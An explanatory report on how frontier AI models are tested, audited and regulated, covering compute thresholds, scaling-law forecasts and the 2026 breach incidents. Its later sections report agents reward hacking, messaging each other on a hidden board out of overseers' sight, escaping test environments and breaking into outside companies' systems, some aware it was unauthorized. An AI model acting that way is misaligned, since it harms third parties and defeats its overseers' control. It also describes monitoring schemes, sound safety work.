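# Safety audits and pre-deployment testing of very large AI models

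## How a very large model is made and where safety checks fit

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all run on frontier models. Developers test these models for danger, partly to learn whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and partly to see whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Pre-deployment testing consists of the evaluations and attack exercises done before a model is released or used inside the company. Developers long set their own rules for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the rules that arrived in 2025. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and California and New York enacted their own laws by the end of the year.

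### The life of one model

A large training run starts with a plan for how much data and how many chips to use, and how many weeks to train. Models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable, so the company can use the plan to forecast roughly what the finished model will do and assess the risks. It can also assess whether it could protect the finished model from theft, since a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The company then decides whether and when to begin training. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November 2026 to January to tighten security and improve alignment, which is the match between what a model does and what people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no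 particular incident caused the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January fell short.

Pretraining, the first long pass over data, comes next. Computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights to improve its predictions of text. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can test them while training continues. If a checkpoint performs unexpectedly well, they have grounds to pause training or tighten security. A weak result is less informative, because a half-trained model may hold knowledge it has not yet learned to use. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger measures. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI holds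 back deployment until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Post-training then shapes how the model acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The model may already run code and use tools during this stage, so developers need to monitor what it does as well as test it. They can still correct bad behavior by changing the training. Outside groups have also begun to examine this stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes arrangements from November 2026 under which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while the research group Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own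 post-training evaluations. Developers may also pause work at this stage for security reasons, as OpenAI did in August 2026, when it held a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models until it could move them to better-protected systems.

The developer's staff usually start using the model before the public sees it, a stage called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper stress that the model is by then doing real work. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may let it read private code, alter experimental software or launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot could do on the company's servers. Developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research itself, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that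 outsiders have little oversight of this.

The natural time for a safety check is before more people get access to a model. OpenAI required alignment evaluations before broader internal deployment of Astra. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The results of these checks affect who in the company may use the model, and with what permissions.

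Developers can release a model in stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders send requests. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, writes that Anthropic at first limited the release of its Mythos model, an early version of which had broken out of an isolated test computer and gained broad internet access. The developer can use evidence from a small group's real work to decide whether to widen access, hold it steady or add safeguards.

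Before general release, the developer gathers its results into a system card, a public report on the model and its tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer sometimes pauses the release instead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports such a pause at the end of November.

Testing continues because developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the tools it can reach. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without giving outside testers access to retest them. Developers can use new test results to decide whether to keep an update, restrict it or roll it back.

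### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and government review

Suppose a developer says its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. People could check that claim in four different ways, which public discussion often fails to distinguish.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model several hundred questions about growing and handling viruses and compare its answers with those of specialists, or count how often it refuses. The result is a score on a known set of tasks, and it is only as good as those tasks. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers a November 2026 Anthropic paper on this weakness: a model may refuse a blunt question but answer it after a user has slowly changed the context.

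In a red-team exercise, testers look for what attackers can make the model do. They don't work from a fixed list. They might pose as vaccine researchers, wrap the request in a story, or rephrase it until something works. One success proves that a vulnerability exists, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that there is none, since a better-funded attacker might have kept going. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their computer systems, because a simulated attack by a hostile state may fail where a real one would succeed.

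In a safety audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check whether the developer ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that full audits of this kind did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first basic examples. Most outside evaluators at that time had only the access of an ordinary user. So when a company announces that external experts have tested its model, the testing may have been a few weeks of red-teaming through the public interface, which is useful but much less thorough than an audit.

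In a government review, a public authority examines the model or the developer's evidence. It may run its own evaluations and attack exercises, and it may or may not have any power over what the developer does next. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a White House framework of August 2026 that companies are free to decline. Voluntary review can still change a product. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release.

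### Why release is the usual checkpoint, and why it can come too late

Release is a convenient time to check a model because a specific version is ready to test, a decision is due, and strangers, some with bad intentions, are about to get access. It is also when outsiders can first see evidence about the model. Kwon and Casper note that a public model leads to user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas a model used only inside a company leads to none of these. They trace the practice of imposing duties when a product enters the market to ordinary product law, which assumes that a product is developed first and used later, and that the danger comes from its use.

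METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release can be too late. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys work because the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even before it is released. Thieves can steal its weights, or an employee can secretly misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while the company uses it internally, and sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere.

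METR's argument was largely a forecast when it was published. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check tied to release would not have covered it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tests themselves can therefore cause harm and need containment.

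The stages also differ in how far a company can undo them. It can withdraw a hosted model from the public or tell its staff to stop using one. METR notes that training is harder to reverse, because the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody runs them. A developer cannot undo the release of weights for download, because anyone can copy and share them, and a flaw that testers find later stays in every copy.

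METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also wants earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use, along with better forecasts and tighter security. Lawmakers have been slow to address internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all.

### Drugs, aircraft and company accounts

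Most proposals for checking frontier models borrow from an older industry, and drug approval is the most familiar example. American law made it compulsory only after elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Brundage and colleagues hope that AI can get its safeguards without a similar disaster. Drug approval is attractive for AI policy because companies must send the regulator trial plans and results before and during testing, long before sale. But unlike an approved drug, a model is not fixed and has no stated use. Another difference is that a candidate drug in a laboratory freezer threatens almost nobody. Drug approval also moves more slowly than AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, while he describes a six-week delay in training a model as substantial.

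Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft and would model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation combines design approval, flight tests and compulsory accident reports, and its safety record is excellent. Its best-known warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Before the crashes, Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from management. The comparison with AI fails because engineers know what each part of an aircraft is for, while a model's abilities come out of training and its developer discovers many of them by testing. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which an aircraft cannot do.

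Financial auditing offers a way to handle secrets, since independent accountants read confidential records and publish an opinion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues liken the system card to the financial statement that an auditor checks. They acknowledge that auditing has failed, as at Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for the audit, and that audits in general have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. An accountant can also check a ledger against a bank statement, but even an honest AI auditor would have no comparable record against which to check a claim that a model is safe.

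### What people disagree about

People who support testing still disagree about whether it should be compulsory, who should do it, and whether a bad result should be able to block a release.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, early rules risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic backed transparency laws first. He has since changed his position and wants mandatory third-party tests for models above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, but ANI reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported an earlier essay of his in September. Critics mainly worry that strict rules would restrict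 competition and let established companies shape the standards. A compute threshold would exempt most small firms, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Brundage and colleagues observe that voluntary testing is also unfair, because only careful companies bear the cost.

Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private bodies that the government licenses and inspects. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to match industry salaries. They also want to avoid placing all oversight in one institution. The Boeing and Enron cases are the obvious objections to relying on private auditors, who need protection from the companies they check, especially when those companies pay them.

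Blocking is the most contentious of the three. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Amodei would give government the power to stop or reverse a release, but only in his four areas and with protection against political favoritism. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes legislation on the pace of frontier development itself, which could mean blocking a training run. Even some people who fear advanced AI object to blocking. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back from the public can do harm, because it widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can see. If a regulator could block only the public release, the company could still use the model internally.

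## Which training runs the requirements cover

Amodei's proposed tests would apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, and most laws on frontier models already use such a threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Laws express these totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

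A developer can estimate the compute of a planned run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. Many large models use only some of them for any given piece of text, and N counts only those. D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

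The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active weight that training on each token requires. To predict what follows a token, the computer multiplies each active weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. It then compares the prediction with the real text and works backward through the model's layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the weights, to adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, to carry the correction back to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the prediction did, which adds four operations per weight. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as those that relate each token to earlier ones, whose number grows with the length of the text.

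Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model. That is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 10% below the 10^26 threshold in three US states. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The model now exceeds the state threshold if the law counts post-training.

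Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to train on them. Generation takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes six more. At that rate, 2 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 5 trillion tokens of attempts. If only the training step counted, as a developer might argue, the extra compute would fall to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, still over the threshold.

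Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed, it will reach 9 × 10^25 FLOP in about 52 days. An auditor who can see both the model's design and the chip records can check one estimate against the other.

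### Where the laws draw the line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which its developer must test. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission give this classification to a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. The developer of a model above the threshold may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

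The American threshold began at the federal level. California's figure of 10^26 matches the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) adds a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", but most of the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same figures.

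New York's legislature first passed a bill whose definition also required more than $100 million in compute costs, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the cost test to New York, but the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such test.

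South Korea also uses a 10^26 threshold, but only as one of three conditions. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

| Jurisdiction | Compute line | Other tests | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None above the line; the Commission may designate models below it | Since August 2025 |
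| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Since January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | From January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP | Cutting-edge technology and likely widespread, significant effects | Since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |

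These laws do not cover a model that can do only one thing, however much compute was used to train it. The three states cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The EU first checks whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a rough sign that it is. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, is above that figure but still falls outside the rules.

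### Which computation counts

The three state laws, in almost the same words, count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The model in the example above therefore becomes a frontier model during post-training, even though its pretraining stopped below the threshold. In California and New York, a company that has started a run counts as a frontier developer if it intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so it cannot wait until the last week of training to find out whether the law applies.

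The EU counts the cumulative computation used for training. A recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of computation to have a large model write training text for a smaller one could therefore have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's.

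South Korea's science ministry has drafted a notice that would count all computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but would let companies exclude computation that made no substantial contribution to performance. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) that the draft does not define "substantial contribution". The objection is reasonable, because developers learn a great deal from failed experiments and could argue either way about whether those experiments improved the final model.

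### When another company changes the model

If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company downloads the weights and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the total is above 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used that much.

The state laws do not clearly settle this case. Their definition of a frontier model adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, which suggests that the new version qualifies. However, California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, and the second company used only a fifth of that amount. On a strict reading, the new version is a frontier model, but no frontier developer made it. California's earlier *SB 1047* would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but Governor Gavin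 Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Under the EU's guidelines, the second company becomes responsible as a provider if its new training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. In this example, a third is 3 × 10^25, so the second company stays below the threshold. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work puts the company well above it. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, whereas other modifiers need only document their own changes.

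South Korea's guidelines cover changes to a model based on their kind as well as their size. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists retraining at least a third of the parameters, changing the model's architecture, and fine-tuning that alters its scope or risks. A short fine-tuning run can alter every parameter with little compute, so South Korea may cover changes that fall far below the European threshold.

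BSA argues that the Korean draft places too much responsibility on a company that modifies another developer's model. If the changes bring the model under the law, the company must assess risks from the model's whole life, including training that it did not carry out and cannot inspect. The original developer has no duties if its own model stayed below the threshold. BSA would limit the second company's duties to the risks that its changes create. That is fairer to the second company, but it would leave nobody responsible for risks from the original training unless the law also required the original developer to share what it knows.

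### How many models cross each line

Outsiders can only estimate how much computing a training run used, because many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had reached 10^26, though Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

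South Korea's government believed in January 2026 that no existing model met its test, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Given Epoch's estimates, that seems unlikely if the test considers only compute, so the two additional conditions may exclude models that would count as frontier models in California.

If the forecast is right, a fixed threshold that first applied to a handful of leading companies will cover dozens of models within a few years, including some well behind the frontier.

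### Why lawmakers use compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know a model's training compute early. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the AI Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so a developer can tell before the run ends whether it will exceed the threshold. The developer can then prepare tests and tighten security during training, whereas a trigger based on the finished model's abilities would come too late for this.

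A compute threshold is also simple to apply. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and preferred a single number that reflects both model size and the amount of data. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

A company would also find it hard to hide a false compute figure from its own employees. A run of this size occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and many employees know how long it lasted and how large the model is. The cloud provider or data center has records too. Outsiders would find a false figure much harder to detect, so a compute threshold works best when auditors can inspect those records or employees can safely report a false total.

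### Where compute fails as a measure of danger

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, weakens the link between compute and ability. The small model acquires some of the large one's skills with a fraction of the compute. The EU has partly closed this gap. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the EU's guidelines count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. The state laws count modifications to a "preceding foundation model", but a distilled model can have entirely new weights, so a company might reasonably claim that it is a separate model. The problem is worse when a company distills a competitor's model by collecting its answers, because the company may not know how much compute was used to train the competitor's model.

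If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take less than 10^25 FLOP within four years. Models with dangerous abilities could therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold even while ordinary commercial models rise above it.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model below both the EU and American thresholds that rivaled OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Pinsent Masons treats DeepSeek as a challenge to the EU threshold for this reason.

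Training compute also excludes the compute used when people run a model. By reasoning for longer, or attempting a problem 100 times and keeping the best answer, a model can succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail. Two customers with the same model may therefore have access to very different abilities, depending on how much they can afford to spend on running it.

The European Commission can amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. California also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

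These weaknesses matter less if compute is used only to decide who must run tests. If a model above the compute threshold turns out to be harmless, the developer has spent some money on testing. Treating a model below the threshold as safe is a more serious error.

### Capability, revenue and the developer as triggers

A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the country's compute threshold as blunt and favors oversight based on performance. The EU already allows the Commission to act on measured capabilities, and the National Security Agency has a classified capability test for the US government's voluntary reviews. A capability trigger would cover a small but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. However, someone must test the model to learn whether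 the law requires tests. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason not to try hard.

Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a revenue test spares universities and small firms heavy paperwork. But revenue is almost useless for judging how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties in all three states. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company may release a powerful model well before it qualifies as large.

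The law could also cover the developer as a whole, for example any company that spends more than a set amount each year on frontier AI research. The same rules would then cover the company's security, its internal use of models and its distilled models, and it could not avoid them by splitting its work into several runs just below the compute threshold. The state laws do this in part, since their heavier duties depend on the size of the company, but a company must still train one model above 10^26 FLOP before any of the duties apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still faces in carrying out its law. A spending test would need to define frontier research, or it would also cover banks and carmakers that spend heavily on AI without building frontier models.

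## Checks before and during training

With a compute threshold, a developer knows early that a training run will need testing. The developer can do the first check before the model exists, by writing an assessment of what it will probably be able to do and what could go wrong during training. The European Union expects developers to assess risk throughout a model's life, and in October 2026 three US agencies recommended an assessment before training starts.

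The assessment needs to cover the model and the computer systems around it. Many training tasks let a model run code, so the assessors need to know which networks, passwords and shared services that code could reach, and whether anyone would notice if it did. They should also decide in advance which test results would stop the run, because managers who have already spent months on training have a strong reason to set the limit just above the latest score.

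A model needs an assessment even if the company will never sell it. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Forecasting ability from smaller models

To estimate what a large model will be able to do, a developer first trains a series of much smaller ones by the same method. It measures each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. The losses usually lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

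L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is avoidable error. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. The developer finds A and α by fitting the curve to the small models.

Suppose models trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP have losses of 2.10, 2.02 and 1.956, and the best fit gives E = 1.70. Subtracting E from each loss leaves avoidable errors of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256, so the avoidable error shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. Three more tenfold increases would bring it down to about 0.13, so the developer can forecast a loss of about 1.83 for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

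A more detailed version separates the size of the model from the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this form:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The developer can use the formula to check whether a planned model is too large for its data. If it is, adding text would reduce the loss more than adding parameters would.

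These forecasts can be very good. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

However, a loss of 1.83 is little help in judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so chance variations largely cancel out. But most of those predictions concern ordinary text, so the few that depend on knowing how to break into a server barely affect the average.

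Performance on tasks with many steps is especially hard to forecast. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36%, and at 99% it succeeds 82%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task. The small models all score close to zero, so the developer has no trend to extend.

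Developers can partly get around this by forecasting success on single steps, or by giving a small model thousands of attempts and counting its rare successes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Post-training and better tools can also add skills that a pretraining curve does not capture. A forecast is therefore more useful for deciding when to test and how much security to prepare than for showing that a model will be safe.

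### How far apart to test checkpoints

Developers test checkpoints partly to check whether the forecast was right. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities take specialists a lot of time, so a developer cannot run them on every checkpoint and has to choose how often to run them.

One approach is to test each time training compute grows by a fixed multiple. In a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the first test could come at 10^25 FLOP, with another after each fourfold increase. The table assumes the same 50,000 chips as the earlier hardware example.

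| Test | Compute so far | Share of the run since the previous test | Days since the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10^25 FLOP | 6% (since the start) | 6 (since the start) |
| Second | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 19% | 17 |
| Third | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 75% | 69 |

The developer tests the model only three times and uses three quarters of the compute between the last two tests. That share would be half if the developer tested after every twofold increase in compute, and 83% if it tested after every sixfold increase.

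The scaling law supports spacing tests this way. Each fourfold rise in compute removes the same proportion of the avoidable error, about 13% in the example above, so the model's average error should fall by a similar proportion between consecutive tests. But the last interval is so long that a model that gains a dangerous ability in its first week could keep it for two months before anyone tests for it, and thieves could steal the weights in the meantime. Tests at every 2 × 10^25 FLOP would come about 12 days apart. A developer could run eight of these if most were automatic and only a surprising result led to thorough testing.

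In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", including in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the raw total adjusted for more efficient training methods. Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold rise, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set the testing interval at a twofold rise, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise.

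Companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer has the twofold rule. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety policy again, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's 2026 policy centers on risk reports every three to six months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers choose trigger points for lighter tests, for example based on time, compute or stage of development.

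More flexible timing makes sense now that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. But flexible timing also makes a missed test harder to spot. Under the fourfold rule, an auditor who knew a run's compute could work out when each test was due.

### Why an unfinished model can look weaker than it is

A low score from a checkpoint is poor evidence about the finished model. One reason is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually keep it fairly high for much of a run so that the model learns quickly, then lower it toward the end, which lets the weights settle and reduces the loss. Developers also often save some of their best material on mathematics, science and code for the last part of pretraining. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has not yet benefited from either.

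A checkpoint from pretraining has not had post-training, so it may respond to an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer, because exam papers usually continue that way. It also cannot reliably use tools or work on a long task.

Testers can correct for some of this. They can train a copy of the checkpoint briefly with a falling learning rate, then give it a short round of post-training before testing it. They can also compare the checkpoint with an earlier model at the same stage. If the earlier model scored 20% halfway through training and 55% at the end, a new model that scores 30% halfway may finish well above 55%. Neither method is exact, so the developer should still leave a safety margin by acting before a checkpoint reaches the dangerous level.

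### Monitoring reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model can do harm between tests. Training also strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, including cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended, such as looking up the answers online.

OpenAI found a great deal of cheating when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach. As training went on, the agents, which are copies of a model that work on tasks with tools, searched more often for hidden files and test code and sent each other more unauthorized messages. Training reinforced some of the cheating. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward.

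If staff had watched these rates during training, they might have seen the problem weeks before the breach. But OpenAI made its monitor better at finding this behavior after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so a monitor running at the time would probably have caught less.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system OpenAI has since introduced, in which automatic classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious security violation and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning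 and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach began with a problem in training two months earlier. OpenAI had intended many of its agents to work alone and offline. On May 12, one of them left a note for other agents in an internal software library, and they came to use the library as a message board. Two weeks later, an agent found a way onto the internet.

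An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. This did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the library. The security team's repair also wiped the message board, and evaluations resumed. The managers who led the response did not know about the messages.

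By July 8, the agents had rebuilt the board. They were working on a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and over the next few days they entered the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. Some agents reasoned that this was probably unauthorized and continued anyway. Most already had the answer they needed, but many kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

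Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's full technical report.

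OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The earliest case dated from April. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the internet connection open. The models were told they had no internet access, and in some cases they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

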